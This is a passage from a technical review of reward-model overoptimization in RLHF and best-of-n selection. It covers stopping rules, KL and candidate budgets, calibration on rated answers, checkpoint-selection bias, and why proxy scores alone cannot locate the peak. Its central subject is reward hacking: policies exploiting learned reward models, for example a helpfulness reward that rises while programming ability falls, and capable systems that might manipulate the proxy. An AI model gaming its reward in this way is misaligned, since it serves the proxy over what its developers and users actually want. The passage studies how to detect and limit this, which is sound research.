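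Second, suppose the flaw is rarer, so that true reward is u − u¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Higher scores now mean worse answers only in the top 0.09% of the ranking. A sample of 100 labeled answers has about a 91% chance of containing none of these. The estimated angle would then be practically zero, and the rule would let the number of candidates grow far past 100, where true reward peaks.

### Computing occupancy measures

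Occupancy measures are hard to obtain for agents that act over many steps. A developer can estimate them by running the policy many times and counting how often it takes each action in each state, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Exact values require solving a system of equations with one unknown for each action in each state. This is manageable for their largest random environments, with 512 states and up to 4 actions, but not for an agent whose state includes the contents of a computer's files.

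Finding MR₁ requires another large matrix calculation, which Karwowski and colleagues say takes too much computation in environments with many states. They designed an approximation but did not implement it. Exact steepest ascent was impractical even in their main experiments, so they used the other two training methods to approximate its path.

A model that gives single answers avoids part of this problem, because developers can compute the probability of any answer and use samples to estimate distances.

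### Stopping to improve the proxy

Karwowski and colleagues also describe a procedure for continuing past the stopping point. When a step fails the test, the developer obtains a better proxy with a smaller bound on its error, then resumes training from the same policy. If the bounds are always correct and shrink toward zero, the procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward after finitely many improvements to the proxy.

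In the square, training first stops at (1, 0.75). Suppose new expert judgments show that extra details do some harm for the second type of request, and the developer replaces the proxy with 2p − 0.5q. The new proxy is 12.5 degrees from the true reward, and the developer uses a bound of 13 degrees. The best direction is now down the edge, where the new proxy gains 0.5 per unit of distance, just above the threshold of 0.46. Training therefore continues to (1, 0), and true reward rises from 1.25 to 2, higher than at any point on the original path.

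The proof assumes that a better proxy and a valid bound are available on request. In practice, the developer would have to derive both from new measurements of the true reward, and a bound that is too small could again let true performance fall.

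## Can a budget set in advance replace a stopping rule?

A budget is much simpler than a rule based on angles. Before optimization starts, the developer sets a limit, such as 16 candidates per request or 400 training steps. Any such limit restricts how far the proxy is optimized, but it stops optimization near the true objective's peak only if the developer already knows something about the proxy's quality. In the published examples that work well, developers gained that knowledge by measuring the true objective at some point.

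### Caps on candidates and training steps

A cap on the number of candidates is the easiest limit to interpret. With n candidates, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, whatever the proxy or request. This bound is 1.8 nats for 16 candidates and 8.0 nats for 8,192.

The cap also gives a guarantee that a limit on KL divergence does not. Best-of-n picks one of n draws from the starting policy, so it can make any kind of answer at most n times as likely as before. If the starting policy invents a detail in one of every thousand summaries, best-of-16 will do so in at most 1.6%, even if the proxy gives those summaries its highest scores. Reinforcement learning could raise the share to about 36% at the same KL divergence (1.8 nats). The guarantee weakens as n grows (for 1,000 candidates the limit is 63%), and it doesn't show where true performance peaks.

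A step budget that suits one model may be wrong for another, because the same number of training steps can produce different amounts of divergence. In the runs of Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, but more slowly for the policy with 6 billion parameters than for the one with 1.2 billion. PPO also limits each update, which slows the growth by an amount that depends on its settings.

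Their formula for reinforcement learning gives the gain lost by misjudging the budget. If divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, the distance d grows in proportion to the number of steps. A run with x times the ideal number of steps then keeps a fraction x(1 − ln x) of the peak gain. Half the ideal number keeps 85% of the gain, twice the number keeps 61%, and 2.7 times the number keeps none. A low budget is therefore the better choice for a developer who is unsure where the peak lies, although it also cuts short runs that would never have declined.

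### Shorter planning horizons

A bounded task may also limit how far ahead an agent plans. In a Markov decision process, the discount factor γ controls this. At γ = 0.5, rewards more than a few steps away hardly count, while at γ = 0.99, rewards hundreds of steps away can still matter.

Karwowski and colleagues varied γ between 0 and 1 in random environments with 8 to 64 states and found slightly smaller falls in true performance when γ was low. On their fitted line, the average fall rises from 0.3% of the range between the worst and best policies when γ is 0 to 1.0% when γ is 1. The correlation is 0.07, so γ accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the size of the fall.

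The result comes from discounting the true reward by the same γ as the proxy, so it compares short-term tasks with long-term ones. It doesn't show that a short-sighted agent would do better at a long-term task. A summarizer that gives one answer per request already has the shortest possible horizon, and its true performance can still fall.

### A KL penalty as early stopping

Language model developers often use a softer budget. They reduce the proxy reward by λ times the KL divergence, so training settles where the gain in proxy reward from further divergence no longer exceeds the added penalty.

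In the idealized training described earlier, maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to early stopping. It produces the same policy as training without a penalty and stopping after an amount of training s = 1/λ, so a larger penalty corresponds to stopping earlier.

Gao and colleagues found something similar in real training. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several penalties. Larger penalties made the divergence level off sooner, but the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without a penalty.

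At the same divergence, the runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than the runs without one, so the two methods produced different policies that happened to get similar gold scores. The higher proxy scores didn't raise the gold scores, possibly because runs with a penalty need more steps to reach a given divergence and the extra steps exploit the proxy's errors. This result can't hold for every proxy, because if a proxy matched the gold model almost perfectly, a method that gained more proxy score per nat would also gain more gold score per nat.

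Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also noticed that PPO's built-in restraint, which compares each policy with a recent one rather than the starting one, seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they don't know why.

Other evidence on the penalty is mixed. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, though reaching that divergence may take more steps. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* found that runs with a KL penalty overoptimized at smaller divergences than its own method could safely reach. Its explanation is that a policy can stay within a given divergence and still produce outputs that the reward model can't score reliably. A limit tight enough to exclude every unreliable output also excludes many good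 ones.

Using a penalty means choosing its weight, λ, instead of choosing when to stop. This is no easier without the true objective, and Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose λ. The right λ also depends on the scale of the proxy, since doubling every proxy score has the same effect as halving λ.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some recent projects with rule-based rewards, such as checks of a final answer in mathematics, dropped the KL penalty because it slows training and may not help. They warn that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge. They instead penalize the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy away from narrow spikes in the proxy score. This did better than a KL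 penalty in their tests, but the developer still has to choose the strength of the gradient penalty, and the tests don't show that it avoids broad regions where the proxy is wrong.

### How much optimization the data can support

In theory, the right budget should depend on how much the proxy's training data reveals about the true objective. Aouad and colleagues ask how a limit on an agent's capability should grow with M, the number of comparisons. Their model is similar to the one in which Marklund and colleagues imposed such a limit.

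Their model contains a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, so p describes how much the responses to different prompts overlap. The starting policy picks a suitable response without knowing anything about the rewards. The optimized policy picks after seeing M comparisons between pairs of responses, and its average KL divergence from the starting policy may be at most K. Its gain Δ in average true reward then satisfies

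$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two parts, one for each term in the minimum:

- **The KL budget.** The starting policy chooses blindly, so the reward of its choice has the original normal distribution. Raising the mean of that distribution by Δ takes a divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²). With a budget of K, the gain is therefore at most σ√(2K).
- **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, so the policy cannot beat a perfect choice among those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. A small correction for prompts with no suitable compared response gives the 1 in the formula.

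Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large M and K, a policy can achieve at least about 1/√2, or 71%, of this ceiling. The policy takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair to get a complete ranking, and chooses the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. If the comparisons are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win works nearly as well, given enough comparisons.

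Increasing K beyond ln(1 + 2pM) is useless because the data then limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in proportion to ln(pM). A developer who increases K more slowly gives up improvement, and one who increases it faster risks overoptimization.

The table shows what this implies for the smallest and largest datasets in their experiment if every response suits every prompt (p = 1). Gains are in standard deviations of true reward, and the parentheses give the number of candidates at which best-of-n has the same divergence.

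| | 600 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the gain | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Gain from a complete ranking | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Budget at which the ceiling stops rising | 7.1 nats (3,300) | 13.3 nats (1.6 million) |
| Budget that the complete ranking needs | 3.5 nats (90) | 6.7 nats (2,100) |

Collecting 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 37%. With less overlap, the ceiling is lower but rises faster. At p = 0.01, the same increase in data raises it by 84%.

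### Why the law does not give a stopping point

The theorem puts a ceiling on how much a policy can gain, and that ceiling stays flat once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM). It doesn't imply that true performance will fall. In the proof that a policy can approach the ceiling, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons. The average score under that proxy equals the average true reward, so a larger budget can never do harm. True performance can fall only with a worse proxy, such as a neural network that misjudges responses unlike those in its training data, and the theorem's model doesn't describe such errors.

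The constants are also too loose to set a budget. With 300,000 comparisons, the two budgets in the table differ by a factor of two in nats but more than 700 in candidates. In addition, p is unknown because it is a stylized measure of how far the comparisons generalize from one prompt to another.

A developer who has located one peak could use the law to adjust the budget for a new dataset. Suppose true performance peaked at 4 nats, or 147 candidates, with M = 10,000 comparisons, and the developer now has 100,000. If p is 1 and the best budget is some unknown multiple of ln M, the new budget is 5 nats, or about 400 candidates. If the best budget is exactly ln(1 + 2pM) and p is unknown, the new budget is 6.3 nats, or about 1,500 candidates. The law rules out a tenfold increase in nats but doesn't determine which of these two budgets is right.

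A best-of-n experiment by Aouad and colleagues, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, supports the law's general form. For each of three proxy sizes, they tested ten proxies trained on different amounts of data on 128 new prompts, then fitted several formulas to the proxies' peak gold scores.

For the smallest proxy, ln M and its square root each explained about 99% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. When the labels were noisy, ln M fit slightly better than its square root. For the two larger proxies, the square root of ln M fit noiseless data significantly better than every alternative. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates training with a KL penalty.

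These fits concern the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they support the budget rule only indirectly. Each formula also had two free constants, so the fits test its shape but not the σ√2 in the theorem. With the largest dataset, 8,192 candidates reach a divergence of 8.0 nats, well short of the 13.3 nats at which the ceiling stops rising for p = 1.

The good fit is also somewhat surprising because the experiment differs from the model. None of the evaluated responses appeared in the comparisons, so the model, taken literally, would predict no gain. Real reward models generalize from seen responses to similar ones, whereas the responses in the model are independent. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a greater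 variety of prompts. Gold scores were also not quite normally distributed. In four prompts that the researchers examined, high scores were rarer than a normal distribution implies.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) takes a different approach to choosing n. Its guarantee for best-of-n requires the number of candidates to be at least a constant times

$$C \ln\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

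where ε is the reward model's error, R_max is the largest possible reward, and C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the answers of a better policy. If good answers make up 1% of what the starting policy writes, C is about 100. With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula then gives 230 candidates times the unknown constant. Even with the best n, the guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). Estimating ε and C requires knowing which answers are good, so this budget also depends on measurements of the true objective.

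### A short phase of preference training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, describes a budget of this kind in a large training run. The developers used rules to check answers in mathematics, programming and logic because they had seen policies exploit learned reward models in large-scale training. For general requests, they needed a reward model for helpfulness, which they trained on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by an earlier DeepSeek model.

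The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers used preference rewards only in the last 400. They say that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. In one example run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

Some evidence thus supported the limit of 400 steps. The developers could observe the fall in programming ability because programming solutions are easy to check. The helpfulness of general advice has no such test, and it might peak earlier or later than programming ability.

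Their KL penalty was a weak limit by comparison. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, its coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The penalty therefore restrained movement within each block of 400 steps but not the total distance from the original policy. For 66,000 comparisons and p = 1, Aouad and colleagues' ceiling stops rising at 11.8 nats, but converting 400 steps into nats requires a record of the divergence.

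### How many attempts to allow against imperfect tests

There is better evidence for limits on repeated attempts. A common way to get working code from a language model is to generate solutions until one passes a set of tests. The tests are only a proxy for correctness, because a wrong program can pass them.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how many attempts to allow. They generated 200 solutions for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and used its original tests to accept or reject them. A much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, served as the true objective. A correct accepted solution earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points, and a task with no accepted solution scored 0.

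When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. At high enough penalties, the best limit was zero. These limits assume that computing power is free, so the only reason to stop is the risk of accepting a wrong program.

The risk rises with more attempts because the model soon solves the easy tasks, leaving those where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. On any single task, later attempts are no less reliable than earlier ones, because each attempt is independent. Suppose that on half of the tasks, each attempt has an 80% chance of being correct and no wrong solution passes. On the other half, each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing. The table shows the average score per task.

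| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions cost nothing | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Wrong solutions cost 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Wrong solutions cost 4 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.19 | −0.66 |

If a wrong solution loses c times as much as a correct one gains, another attempt is worthwhile only when more than c/(1 + c) of the solutions that first pass on that attempt are correct. When c is 4, that share is 80%.

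*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the same effect in mathematics. If a share α of a model's answers to a problem is correct, a wrong answer passes with probability ε, and a share ρ of all answers passes, then a passing answer is wrong with probability (1 − α)ε/ρ. Suppose ε is 5% and every correct answer passes. A passing answer then has a 5% chance of being wrong on a problem where half of all answers pass, and a 37% chance on a problem where one in eight passes. Human experts who rechecked passing answers also found more errors on problems that had needed more attempts.

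The best limit varies widely between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong solutions rose sharply with more attempts. It rose slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and their best limits were much higher. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. They point out that how much harm a wrong solution does depends on the application, so a limit of five is not a general recommendation.

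*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a limit, which a developer can calculate in advance, on the harm done by a test that accepts some wrong answers. Such a test lowers the success rate after N attempts by at most N times its average false-positive rate, compared with a test that never accepts a wrong answer. If wrong answers pass 0.5% of the time, the success rate after ten attempts falls by at most 5 percentage points. The developer has to measure the false-positive rate on answers already known to be right or wrong, and it may be different for another model.

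With this kind of accept-or-reject selection, the expected success rate on a task never falls as the number of candidates grows. It rises toward a ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the program instead submits the highest-scoring answer, the success rate tends toward the share of top-scoring answers that are correct, which may be lower than the success rate with only a few candidates.

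Iyengar compared fixed rules with a method that sets the budget from a small pilot on tasks with known answers, typically using 8 to 64 samples per task. The method estimates how hard the tasks are and how often the test is wrong, then chooses the models, the number of candidates and the amount of checking for new tasks. Across several allocation problems in mathematics, science and programming, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

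## How well do a few measurements of the true objective locate the peak?

A few measurements can locate the peak closely enough to keep nearly all the gain, if some of them come from beyond the peak and they capture what the developer actually wants. Measurements taken only before the peak leave its position very uncertain. A developer with a small budget can extrapolate the curve, rate a batch of answers once, or evaluate checkpoints at intervals during training.

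### Extrapolating from low pressure

The least demanding approach is to measure the true objective at a few low levels of optimization, fit a known formula and calculate where the curve will peak. In the best test of this idea, Gao and colleagues chose a best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it also fit their later run with 60,000.

This test was less demanding than it sounds. The formula depends on the distance d, which grows only from 2.43 to 3.16 between 1,000 and 60,000 candidates. Gao and colleagues show the agreement in a graph but give no error for the position of the peak. Their averages were also far less noisy than a small set of human ratings would be.

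They extrapolated the reinforcement learning curves too, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose that formula. The extrapolation depends heavily on the formula. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) removes the unrealistic infinite slope at the start but made the extrapolations substantially worse. Suppose the true curve is d(1 − 0.4 ln d), which peaks at 20 nats. A quadratic that matches it exactly at 1 and 4 nats peaks at 5.3 nats, and stopping there would lose 14% of the possible gain.

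Even with the right formula, errors in the coefficients move the predicted peak. In the earlier best-of-n example (α = 1, β = 0.25), the true peak is at 147 candidates. If the developer's estimate of β is 10% too low, the predicted peak is at about 380. Stopping there loses only about 1% of the gain, because the curve is broad near its top. In reinforcement learning, the distance to the peak depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the same 10% error moves the predicted peak from 106 to 223 nats, and stopping there loses 9% of the gain.

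Small samples can produce much larger errors. Suppose a developer measures average true reward at several values of n on the best-of-n curve above, each with a standard error of 0.05. That takes about 400 rated answers per value of n if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the 95% range for the peak if the measured averages fall exactly on the true curve.

| Candidates at which the developer measures | 95% range for the peak | Gain kept at the two ends of the range |
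|---|---|---|
| 4, 16 and 64 | 32 to 120,000 | 96% and 60% |
| 4, 16, 64 and 1,000 | 70 to 550 | 99% and 98% |

One measurement beyond the peak helps locate it more than all the others, because it shows directly how strongly the curve bends. With best-of-n, the developer can easily get one by sampling more candidates. The first row also supports Choi and colleagues' warning against predicting a later fall from the slight bend they measured at very low pressure.

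Developers could also estimate the coefficients from other proxies, much as Gao and colleagues predicted peak gold scores for reward models of different sizes. But Gao's team advises caution about extrapolating their results to more capable systems, which might learn to actively manipulate the proxy. The early part of a curve doesn't reflect exploits that the policy hasn't found yet.

### Calibrating once on rated answers

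HedgeTune, the algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, replaces the assumed formula with a set of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Generate M answers with the starting policy and obtain both scores for each.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u among these answers.
3. For a trial value of n, estimate how fast average true reward changes as n increases:

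$$R(n) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\,(1 + n\ln u_i)\,u_i^{\,n-1}$$

4. Search for the n at which R(n) is zero, and round it to a whole number.

Here rᵢ is the true score of answer i. In the earlier example where true reward is u − u¹⁰⁰, R is 0.019 at 5 candidates and −0.005 at 20, so the peak lies between them. R is negative at the midpoint, 12.5, and positive at 8.75, and halving the interval further leads to 10.

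HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws a fixed number of candidates and picks each with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the candidate's percentile and λ is called an inverse temperature. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which the percentile and true score of the chosen answer have, on average, zero covariance within a set of candidates. A developer can then keep drawing 50 candidates and lower λ to reduce optimization pressure. However, Khalaf and colleagues note that their single-peak theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n and that simple estimates become numerically unstable for this method.

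As the example with two bands showed, a zero of R can also mark a trough. For best-of-n, the same paired scores give the average true reward at every n, so a developer can easily guard against this by plotting the whole curve and taking its highest point. Gao and colleagues used this kind of estimator to compute scores for all smaller values of n from one pool of samples.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They treated a reward model's scores as the true reward and built a proxy that matched it except among the best summaries, where the proxy fell as true reward rose. They varied this flawed region from 5% to 20% of the summaries. True reward rose and then fell as the number of candidates, n, increased, and HedgeTune found the peak. When the flaw affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10%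 with roughly 50 or more candidates. Because the researchers designed the flaw and had true scores for all the summaries, the test mainly confirms that the calculation works.

In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, true performance peaked, and tuning n or λ reached the peak. With others, it fell from the second candidate onward, so the best choice was a random answer. In a few cases, it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n, which a search that stops early would miss. They describe the tuning in this test as an ordinary hyperparameter search, in which they tried different settings and kept the best.

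That experiment used about 10 million true scores, and it doesn't show how few would have been enough. For the u − u¹⁰⁰ example, we estimate that the standard error of the estimated peak is roughly 5 candidates with 100 rated answers and 2 with 1,000, if answers at the same percentile vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.3. Locating a peak at 1,000 candidates would take far more ratings, since it depends on answers in the top 0.1%. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model or a compute-intensive reward model as the judge, which makes large samples practical but adds that judge's errors.

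The calibration applies to one starting policy, one proxy and one mix of requests. It also works only for methods that select among the starting policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can reach answers that would almost never appear in a sample from that policy.

### Stopping after two declines

A developer therefore has to measure the true objective repeatedly during reinforcement learning. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule based on such measurements for cloud platforms that train many models at once.

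The platform ends a run when the score drops at two evaluations in a row, and it keeps the best checkpoint. By default, it evaluates runs that train on human feedback after every 15% of the planned training.

Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with two others on simulated workloads of 200 jobs, about 80% of which were human-feedback runs. One stopped every human-feedback run at a fixed point, either 50% or 65% of the way through. The other ended a run when its training loss had almost stopped improving.

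| Stopping rule | Stopped runs that were overoptimizing | Overoptimizing runs stopped | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

These figures come from a simulator. Zhang and colleagues programmed 60% of the human-feedback runs to peak between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then lose 0.10 to 0.30 in score, and the other 40% to keep improving. They also made training loss level off at the same stage in both groups, which guaranteed that it would be a poor signal. The results show that the rule can recognize a clear peak despite moderate noise, but not how often real runs look like this. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is a replay on real training records.

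Stopping at a fixed point ends every healthy human-feedback run, so its false alarm rate among those runs must be 100%. The reported 64.5% makes sense only if it also counts other kinds of jobs, which this rule never stops. By the same reasoning, the two-decline rule wrongly stops about 2.3% of healthy human-feedback runs, not the 1.5% that Zhang and colleagues state, though it still does far better than the alternatives.

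### Evaluation noise and frequency

Noisier evaluations made the two-decline rule less reliable in the simulator. The noise was independent from one evaluation to the next, and Zhang and colleagues expect more false alarms if it is correlated or has occasional extreme values.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped runs that were overoptimizing | 100% | 97% | 91% | 81% |
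| Overoptimizing runs stopped | 100% | 98% | 89% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 3% | 7% | 14% |

Evaluating more often saved more computation. The rule saved 24% of the planned computation with an evaluation after every 5% of training, 10% at the default interval, and less than 1% at the longest interval, 30%. At that interval, a run that peaks 65% of the way through has only one more evaluation, at 90%, before it ends. Requiring more declines also delays the stop. The rule triggered 127 stops when it required one decline, 93 when it required two, and 2 when it required four.

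Frequent evaluation increases the chance of a false alarm when a run levels off. This problem is mostly absent from these simulations because their healthy runs keep improving. If a run's scores differ only by independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of falling twice in a row, however precise the evaluation is. The chance of a false alarm is 52% over six evaluations and about 97% over twenty. Stopping on a plateau does little harm unless the run would have improved later.

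A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring a decline larger than the noise, but detecting such a decline may take many questions. If two checkpoints each answer a different set of 500 questions and get about half of them right, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 6 percentage points. Giving both checkpoints the same questions usually narrows this margin, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

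### Thresholds for several reward models

Some developers combine several reward models that each score a different aspect of quality, and these models can stop being useful at different times. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) look for a threshold for each score and then train the policy to hold the scores at those thresholds.

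Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue conversations. One proxy measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for the true objective, they used an average of six other measures of wording and variety. They chose this average because it rose and then fell under both proxies, and they say it isn't meant to model human preferences.

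One study optimized two proxies separately and recorded all the scores along the way. It then fitted a surface that predicts the true score from the two proxy scores, and used the surface's highest point as the pair of thresholds. These differed from the thresholds found for each proxy alone, and they led to better results. The likely reason is that the proxies are correlated, so raising one score also changes the other.

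In the final training run, the policy stays as close as possible to the starting policy while keeping both proxy scores at their thresholds. The algorithm gives a proxy more weight when its score is too low, and can make that weight negative when the score is too high. This method reached better true scores than standard training with fixed weights. Thresholds 10% too low made performance level off sooner, while thresholds 10% too high led to overoptimization. When training ran three times as long, the method remained more stable than standard training because it holds the proxy scores near their thresholds and doesn't depend on stopping at the right step.

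Finding the thresholds this way took ten training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for them within a single run, using the Nelder–Mead method. The search starts with three pairs of thresholds near the starting policy's scores. The policy trains toward each pair until it reaches the pair or has used one-eighth of the training budget, and the researchers then measure its true score. The method then replaces the worst pair with a new one, typically on the opposite side of the other two, and repeats.

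This search performed well with 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for the ten preliminary runs and the final run. Some searches found the best point on the fitted surface, while others settled at a lower peak. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so one of the starting pairs may already have been good. With more than two proxies, the search space would be larger.

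*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* later applied the method to a single learned reward model. The paper trained past the peak several times, compared the proxy with a gold model each time, and used the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. Anyone using human raters instead would have to pay for ratings in each of those runs.

### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

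The lead of the checkpoint with the highest measured score is often partly luck. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. He at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions from each dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7% on one dataset and 41.7% on another. With 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. The ranking of neighboring checkpoints also changed.

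Suppose ten checkpoints would each answer half of all questions correctly. If each is tested on a separate set of 36 questions, the best measured score will be about 13 percentage points too high on average. With 500 questions each, the error is about 3 points. The error is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same questions, because an unusually easy or hard set then tends to raise or lower all their scores together.

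Selection may not fully explain the drop in Verma's scores. Two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and, later, 23.1%. Verma has not resolved the discrepancy but lists possible causes, such as the tool description and how the program extracts answers. Such details can matter more than the number of questions.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows how much the choice of checkpoint can affect published results. Across 24 training runs on reasoning tasks, reporting the best checkpoint instead of the one at a fixed training budget raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points. Picking a checkpoint separately for each benchmark added another 0.5 points. Some of that gain may be real, because the highest-scoring checkpoint can be better than the one at the fixed budget. Several differences of less than a point between methods reversed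 when the checkpoint selection rule changed.

A developer can estimate the inflation by splitting the evaluation questions in half, as *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does. The developer chooses a checkpoint using one half, then scores it on both. If the checkpoint's advantage is larger on the half used to choose it, the difference is an estimate of the inflation. For its main comparisons, the study fixes its choice of checkpoints before testing them on separate questions.

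### When the evaluation becomes a proxy

Choosing the best of ten checkpoints is a form of best-of-n selection, with the evaluation score as the proxy. If the evaluation's only flaw is random noise, picking the top scorer still helps on average, and adding questions reduces the error. A bias that the raters share is worse because it can favor a checkpoint well past the true peak. Collecting more ratings from the same people will then make the developer more confident in the wrong checkpoint without correcting the bias.

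Choosing among ten checkpoints inflates the best score only slightly, but a developer may use the same evaluation for many training runs. Fifty runs with 20 checkpoints each give 1,000 candidates. If every candidate had a true accuracy of 50% and was scored on its own sample of 500 questions, the best score would be about 7 points too high. Searching for thresholds adds to this bias, because each new pair depends on earlier evaluations. Moskovitz and colleagues used one evaluation score both to set their thresholds and to compare the methods. They allowed the standard method as many tuning runs, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the bias from the scores.

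*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids a separate evaluation set by ranking checkpoints by their recent training rewards on the hardest problems. A window of ten training steps captured most of the useful signal. The experiments used mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer, so the training reward is close to the true objective. With a flawed reward model, this method would choose checkpoints using the same proxy that training had overoptimized.

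For a task such as summarization, it is safer to set aside some requests and, if possible, better-informed raters for a final test. The test gives an unbiased estimate only if it wasn't used to choose the checkpoint. If the developer gets a bad result and tries another checkpoint on the same test, the test becomes part of the selection.

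## Can the peak be located without measuring the true objective?

No rule can reliably locate the peak from proxy scores and outputs alone. Methods that need no new measurements of the true objective rely on an extra assumption or on earlier information, usually the human comparisons that trained the reward model. They can warn of errors specific to one reward model but tend to miss errors that come from the comparisons.

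### Why the proxy and the outputs are not enough

Suppose a developer trains a policy for T steps and the average proxy score P(t) rises throughout. In case A, true performance equals P(t) at every step. In case B, it equals P(t) up to step k and then falls as fast as the proxy rises, so it equals 2P(k) − P(t). Training uses only the proxy, so the policies, outputs and scores are identical in both cases. Any stopping rule that uses only these must stop at the same step, τ, in both cases.

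The best stopping point is T in case A and k in case B. If the rule stops somewhere between them, the losses in the two cases add up to

$$\bigl[P(T)-P(\tau)\bigr] + \bigl[P(\tau)-P(k)\bigr] = P(T)-P(k)$$

So at least one of the losses is at least half of this total. If the proxy score is 4 at step k and 10 at the end, the rule loses at least 3 points in one of the cases. Stopping before k would lose more than 6 points in case A. Choosing the stopping point at random doesn't help, because the expected losses still add up to at least 6.

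Case B can arise when later policies write answers that earlier ones almost never wrote, since those answers may score badly on the true objective. The summarizer example included a similar pair of true rewards, and only one of them fell at the end of the same training path.

Reading the outputs helps only if the reader knows something about which outputs are good. A person who notices invented details in the summaries is measuring the true objective. A program that flags repetitive text relies on the assumption that repetition is bad.

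Karwowski and colleagues add a bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, and Aouad and colleagues assume a particular relationship between data and achievable gain. Most other methods reuse the original comparisons. These are also measurements of the true objective, but people made them before optimization, on answers from an earlier policy.

### A second reward model

One way to reuse the comparisons is to train a second reward model on data that the first has not seen. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran the split-data experiment described earlier with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. At every size, the held-out model eventually gave lower scores than the model being optimized against. Larger reward models were more robust.

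The separation doesn't mark the peak. We can write the two models' scores for an answer as

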